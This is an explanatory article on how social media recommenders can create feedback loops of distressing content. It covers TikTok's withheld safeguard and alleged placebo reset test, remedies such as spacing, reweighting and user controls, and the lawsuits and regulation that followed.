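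An average effect of 0.04 SD could reflect a slight effect on everyone, a moderate effect on a fifth of users, or many other combinations. The small average therefore doesn't show that social media is safe for everyone, or that it badly harms a minority.

To show that such a minority exists, researchers would need to predict who is in it. They could then run much smaller trials. Detecting an average effect of 0.04 SD takes about 9,800 people per group, but a trial made up entirely of people harmed by 0.8 SD would need only about 25. If vulnerable people were easy to recognise, for example because they already had depression, even modest trials of them should show large benefits.

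Some groups may be affected more than others. In the 2020 election trial, the effect of leaving Instagram came mainly from women under 25, and the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. But Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, and when researchers split a sample in many ways, some groups will differ by chance. In the review of 35 experiments, trials whose participants used social media more at the start found larger improvements in anxiety. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports benefits among frequent users who already had symptoms such as depression or anxiety.

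The effect may also depend on age. A 2022 study of more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21, described by Dolan, found that higher social media use predicted a later fall in life satisfaction only at certain ages, which differed between girls and boys. If vulnerability changes with age in this way, a person could be in the harmed minority at 13 but not at 16, and a trial of university students would miss them.

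The feedback loop suggests that researchers could also look for the minority by examining people's feeds. The minority might include people who linger on distressing videos when they feel low and are then recommended many more of them. Researchers could identify these people from their viewing records and show a random half of them fewer distressing videos. If that half improved no more than the other half, the loop would be unlikely to cause serious harm, whatever the effect of total screen time.

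## Attempts to break the loop

TikTok has run an experiment much like a trial of feeds with fewer distressing videos. In 2021 it developed a change to break up clusters of such videos, and it withheld the change from a random 10% of its US users to find out whether the change reduced use of the app. No published account suggests that TikTok asked users in either group how they felt.

Platforms can weaken the loop by spacing out similar videos, correcting the data a recommender learns from, or showing people things outside their usual interests. They can also stop using people's histories altogether. Users can press "not interested", reset their recommendations or say what they want. Most of these remedies act on the first link, from behaviour to exposure. Kelly and Sharot's labels, which warned people how a page might make them feel, act on the second link.

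### Spacing out similar videos

A spacing rule takes effect after the recommender has scored the candidates. The system goes down the ranked list and skips a video if too many recent ones were on the same topic. If the rule allows one sad video in ten, a feed that would have been half sad videos ends up with 10%.

The real reduction would be smaller, because the system has to recognise sad videos first. If 50 of every 100 videos are sad and the system recognises 70% of them, it finds 35 and cuts those to 10, but misses the other 15. The feed is then 25% sad, even if none of the replacements are sad. The rule also doesn't change the system's estimate of the user's taste, so the sad videos come back if the company relaxes the rule.

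Even so, spacing can apply to videos that ordinary moderation leaves up. Moderators remove videos that break a platform's rules, but most sad videos break none. A TikTok review of one teenager's feed shows how large the difference can be.

### The safeguard TikTok withheld

TikTok switched off its safeguard against echo chambers of harmful content for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people at the time, according to a confidential TikTok document from 2023 that the company handed over in litigation (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). TikTok had announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending such clusters of content, but it did not disclose that one group went without the safeguard, according to a letter to the company from two senators (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

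TikTok tested a safer feed using a backtest, in which most users get a change and a small group keeps the old version for comparison. The test ran for up to a year and examined whether the safer feed reduced the app's "stickiness", meaning how reliably people come back, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026). The document describes the decision as a "delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

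A 16-year-old boy from New York was randomly assigned to the group on 25 January 2022 and died by suicide within a month. According to the document, TikTok's "filter bubble prevention strategies did not take effect on this user by design". TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, while almost 10% broke its rules. Perfect moderation would therefore have removed about 750 videos and left about 5,500 sad or distressed ones.

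TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invested heavily in detecting and removing harmful content. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), the company confirmed in a later court filing that some of its tests leave part of its traffic on the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for those users.

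The review is strong evidence of what the boy saw, but it can't show what he would have seen with the safeguard on. The safeguard may not have been very effective. Amnesty and the UCLA team ran their audits years after TikTok announced it, and their accounts still received large amounts of mental health content. The review also can't show that the videos caused his death. He may have watched them because he was already in distress, they may have deepened that distress, or both. Senator Marsha Blackburn has described him as a happy boy with no mental health problems, but a count of the videos he saw can't confirm or refute that.

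His being in the group without the safeguard doesn't settle the question either. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,500 people in a group of 15 million would die by suicide in a year even if their feeds had no effect. Evidence of cause would have to come from comparing the two groups, for example by finding a higher suicide rate among the 10% than among the 90%, and nobody has published such a comparison.

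TikTok could have compared the groups' moods much more easily. It had assigned users at random, the test lasted for months, and the groups differed only in the safeguard. A short questionnaire answered by about 17,500 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.03 standard deviations. The company could also have looked separately at users whose viewing leaned towards sad videos before the test, since the safeguard would have made little difference to most others.

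The press accounts and the senators' letter mention no measure of mood or wellbeing. The senators did not know whether the safeguard had worked, so they asked TikTok to provide every metric it had used and any difference in exposure between the groups by 1 September 2026.

Holding back a comparison group is the standard way to test whether a safeguard works, so the objection is mainly to how TikTok did it. TikTok included minors, told nobody and used a very large group. With 15 million people, a test can detect a difference of less than 0.001 SD. Differences that small matter only to a company that wants to measure tiny changes in use. With 1% of users, TikTok could still have detected a difference of about 0.002 SD. Its own review recommended shrinking the group to below 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026).

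### Correcting what the system learns

Engineers can also address the reason a topic ranks so highly. The recommender in the two-topic example mistook a topic's larger share of the feed for stronger interest. A common correction gives each response a weight that depends on how likely the system was to show the item:

weight = 1 ÷ probability of showing the item

Suppose a user finishes 60% of sad videos and 50% of others, and sad videos fill 90% of the feed. Out of 1,000 videos, the user finishes 540 sad ones and 50 others, which makes the preference for sad videos look almost 11 times as strong. Weighting divides each count by that group's share of the feed, which gives 600 for sad videos (540 ÷ 0.9) and 500 for others (50 ÷ 0.1). The ratio is now 1.2, the same as 60% to 50%.

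Weighting cannot correct for a topic the system never shows. If the system shows a topic in only one slot out of 1,000, each response counts 1,000 times, so a single accidental viewing can distort the estimate. The correction therefore works best alongside some exploration.

A more basic limit is that the corrected figure still describes behaviour. The correction reduces amplification by the recommender, but it doesn't remove the user's own selection. If someone in a low mood really does finish more sad videos than cheerful ones, a well-corrected recommender will still learn that pattern.

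### When a remedy becomes training data

Exploration limited the narrowing in the two-topic example, but a recommender can also use people's responses to unfamiliar items to hold their attention for longer. This seems to have happened on one of China's largest short-video platforms, according to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026).

The platform wanted to reduce late-night use. It asked 28 celebrities to record short videos, mostly under 30 seconds, in which they told viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users:

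score = usual score + b

Here b is a fixed bonus, which the platform kept secret. It disappeared once a user had received one reminder, so the campaign never caused anyone to get more than one.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the reminders stopped.

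Their explanation is that the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders to put the phone down supplied the missing evidence. When people watched them, the system updated its estimate and kept recommending related videos after the campaign, which helped keep those users on their phones.

The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the 14.75% increase is an average across the whole campaign group, nearly all the extra viewing must have come from the 16% who saw a reminder because of the campaign. Each of them would have added about 91% of an average user's late-night viewing (14.75% ÷ 0.162). The increase was smaller relative to their own habits, because they were already scrolling after 1 a.m., but it is still large for one short clip.

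Habit could explain some of the lasting effect, because people who stay up later for a week may keep doing so. But the categories of video that users received also shifted, which fits the learning explanation better. The study measured time on the app, not sleep or mood.

Similar problems could arise with mental health. Suppose a platform inserts a supportive video about depression into a sad teenager's feed, and the teenager watches to the end. The recommender may treat this as interest in depression and recommend more videos about it, some of them much less supportive. Engineers could prevent this by leaving responses to inserted videos out of the training data. But then if the platform inserted a video about dogs and the teenager loved it, the recommender wouldn't use that response to show the teenager more dog videos.

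### Resets and "not interested" buttons

A reset discards some or all of what the recommender has learned about a user. It should help most when the history is out of date, as it was for the young person who still received self-harm videos years after losing interest in them.

A reset helps less if the user's behaviour stays the same. Most of the automated accounts that Baumann and colleagues ran on TikTok had a feed tilted towards their interest within 200 videos. A person who watches 350 videos a day could therefore undo a complete reset the same day. Those accounts gave unusually strong signals, so real users might take longer. A reset also discards good recommendations, including football, jokes and the recovery videos that some people rely on.

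TikTok's reset has been in dispute since at least 2024, when New York's attorney general, Letitia James, accused the company of misleading the public about how well "Refresh" and other safety tools worked (City & State, 2024). An updated version of her lawsuit, which a judge ordered unsealed in October 2026, also alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" tests in which thousands of users, including teenagers and children, turned on a safety feature that did nothing.

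*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) summarises the state's claims about TikTok's "Algo Refresh" feature. In 2023, TikTok allegedly gave some users who chose the feature a working version and others a placebo, which left their feeds unchanged while they believed they had reset their recommendations. TikTok then allegedly compared how long the two groups stayed on the app and how much advertising revenue they brought in. A product manager allegedly objected internally that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". New York also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users it would reset them.

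TikTok has not had to answer these allegations at trial. The company has broadly denied New York's claims and said that, "like most companies", it regularly tests features to see how they work in the real world. The evidence about the withheld safeguard, however, comes from TikTok's own document, and the company has confirmed the general practice.

Pressing a reset button might make people feel better simply because they have done something about the problem. Researchers can use a fake reset as a placebo to separate that relief from the effect of the new feed. Participants in a drug trial agree beforehand that they may get a placebo, but according to the lawsuit, TikTok's users did not know their reset might be fake, and some of them were trying to get away from harmful content. The outcomes in the complaint, as Novak Jones describes them, are commercial. If TikTok also asked these users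 about their mood, nobody has reported it.

"Not interested" buttons are a milder version of the same remedy, and the young people in earlier interviews called them slow, inconsistent or useless. The Mozilla Foundation titled a chapter on YouTube's controls "Nothing changed". A press is hard to interpret, because a user who presses the button on a video of fresh self-harm injuries could be rejecting the topic, the creator or only the graphic images. If the user has already watched 40 videos on the topic to the end, the system also has far more evidence of interest than of dislike, and only the company knows how much weight it gives to each.

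Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, examined the feed controls on the five platforms most popular with US teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. He identified nine common types, which vary widely between platforms and are quite limited, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy adds that people know little about how platforms label content or how the controls change a feed. For example, a teenager can switch off a topic called "sadness" without knowing whether the platform counts a break-up song as sad.

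### Asking people what they want

In Milli's simulation, ranking tweets by what people wanted to see made the feed more pleasant. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) gave people direct control of a working recommender. They recruited 102 American voters online in late 2021 and recommended them political news from a collection of 40,000 articles.

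Half the participants could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and political leanings on 11 topics, such as guns and healthcare, and could correct it with sliders. The system scored each article as

score = λ × P(up-vote) + (1 − λ) × (topic match + stance match) ÷ 2

where λ sets the balance between the user's behaviour and the slider settings. With λ at 0.5, an article with an 80% chance of an up-vote but an average match of only 0.2 scores 0.5. An article with a 50% chance and an average match of 0.9 scores 0.7 and goes first. A recommender for videos could use the same formula to rank a comedy above a sad video that the user is more likely to finish.

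Compared with people who had no sliders, those with sliders were more likely to move towards milder articles if their first recommendations were politically extreme, and somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes if their first recommendations were milder. The team suggests that readers may be looking for a "sweet spot". A simpler explanation is that the scale has ends. Someone who starts at an end can only move inwards, and someone who starts in the middle can only move outwards, so moving the sliders at random would produce much the same pattern.

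Both groups ended up with less politically diverse news. Many users moved from one extreme to the centre and then received mostly centrist articles, which were milder but all alike. Giving users control over a feed can therefore make it both less extreme and less varied. This may be a good trade for mental health, since few people would object to losing variety if the content removed was self-harm videos.

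The sliders did help people notice how one-sided their recommendations were. A similar display on a video app might show a user that sadness makes up 40% of their feed, which some would find useful and others upsetting. The study did not measure mood, and its groups of 51 people were too small to detect anything but fairly large effects.

People with mental health conditions have their own ideas about what such controls should do. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held seven workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. In groups of two to four, participants discussed their experiences with algorithmic feeds, then designed an ideal platform using craft supplies or a shared online board.

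Participants said they couldn't work out how their actions, the changes in their feeds and their own feelings were connected, a problem the team calls "entanglement". Part of the difficulty is that people have to guess how to signal what they want to the system, and then can't tell whether it worked. Someone who watches a sad video for comfort, for instance, can't indicate that they don't want more of them the next day.

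The participants' designs followed three broad strategies: giving the system context for their actions so that it could account for the feelings behind them, helping them limit their use to healthier amounts, and letting them set preferences explicitly instead of leaving the system to infer them.

These designs exist only on paper, and nobody has tested whether they improve mood. The group was small and mostly young and white, and the researchers recruited largely through social media, so people who had quit it in frustration were less likely to take part. But the workshops identify a problem that engagement data can't reveal, because watch time doesn't show whether a video comforts or hurts the viewer.

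Companies have begun to give users more control over their recommendations. Meta's app Threads launched "Your Algo" in June 2026, building on a February tool called "Dear Algo". According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, such tools also help companies increase engagement. That isn't necessarily bad for users, but companies could choose which requests to honour based on engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which campaigns for better feed design, found that companies often tie employees' performance targets to engagement. An engineer may therefore look unsuccessful after building a control that makes people happier but shortens their visits.

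### Feeds without profiling

The most direct way to cut the first link is to stop using people's histories. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling, and bills in the US Congress, California and other states take a similar approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms*. The alternative might be a chronological feed or one that an algorithm ranks the same way for everyone.

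A feed without profiling can't respond to one person's low mood with more sad videos, but it can still contain some. All three of Amnesty's manual accounts in France received sad videos within five minutes, before TikTok had much history to use. A feed ranked by popularity also has its own feedback loop, because popular videos get more views, although everyone gets the same result.

The experiments with chronological feeds on X found no clear change in wellbeing after seven weeks, but they involved adults on a platform built around following accounts. TikTok relies much more on videos from strangers, so removing personalisation there would change far more of the feed. A teenager with an eating disorder might see fewer dieting videos but also lose the recovery videos, while one with no mental health problems might find the app boring.

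A voluntary option can also help people who have noticed the loop and want to leave it, but someone who finds sad videos comforting has little reason to switch. In August 2026 Meta agreed to offer young users a non-personalised feed as part of a settlement with US states. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agreement also limits under-18s to two hours a day by default and blocks use between midnight and 6 a.m., and that only a parent can lift these restrictions. The time limits apply automatically, but young users have to ask for the non-personalised feed, which is the change most relevant to the loop.

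### Regulators and courts

The European Commission has gone furthest in questioning a recommender's basic design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, which the Commission enforces. It considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, and thinks the parental controls may be ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. It calls for changes such as disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design breach Digital Services Act*).

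The Chinese experiment is relevant to how TikTok would design such breaks. The recommender learns from a reminder shown as a video in the feed, but it would not learn from a screen that interrupts the feed. Users might still dismiss that screen.

The wider EU investigation also covers the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommenders, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. The findings on addictive design are preliminary. TikTok has called them "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

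US states have brought more than two dozen lawsuits accusing TikTok of designing an addictive platform for children and misleading users about its safety. Most rely on consumer protection law. Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (2026), for example, accuses the company of deception about its content and of causing and worsening mental health problems in young people. Under this approach, a state can win by proving that a company misled its users about a safety tool, without proving that a feed made a particular child ill. The placebo allegations therefore matter regardless of what effect a working reset would have had.

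TikTok argues that the First Amendment protects its selection of videos as speech. A New York judge refused to dismiss the state's case against the company in May 2025, and TikTok appealed. At a hearing in April 2026, the appeal judges seemed unconvinced, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt ‘Faceless’ TikTok Algorithm Is Protected Speech* (2026). One asked whether the amendment protects "human beings or artificial intelligence". TikTok is also challenging a California law that restricts minors' access to personalised feeds, and calls the restrictions "plainly unconstitutional", according to MLex's *TikTok files amended complaint against California social media law* (2026).

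In September 2026 TikTok settled with Alabama, whose case was the first state lawsuit against it to be set for trial. The company agreed to pay up to $300 million and to change how the platform works for teenagers in the state. Other states' cases continue. Neither this settlement nor Meta's much larger one establishes whether the companies' recommenders harmed anyone.

Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay more than 40 states up to about $18 billion. Of that, $5.3 billion depends on whether TikTok and Snap commit to similar changes and payments, so the states have an extra reason to press both companies. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts are still open, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

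Lawmakers are also considering rules that would make platforms do more than offer users a choice. Minnesota has passed a law that requires platforms to let users signal what they want and limits algorithms that ignore those signals, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. In August 2026 a US Senate committee unanimously advanced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. The House had passed a related bill in June, after removing that requirement over First Amendment concerns.

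Meta's settlement may produce better evidence than any of these laws. An independent auditor and the states will regularly assess whether Meta's changes work, according to the Alaska Department of Law. They will learn little about mood if they measure only hours of use, and would learn more by asking young users how they feel. But comparing users who choose the non-personalised feed with those who don't would be misleading, because unhappy teenagers may be more or less likely to choose it. Meta could instead show a prompt about that feed to a random half of the young users who agree to take part, and the auditor could compare the two halves' symptoms several months later.
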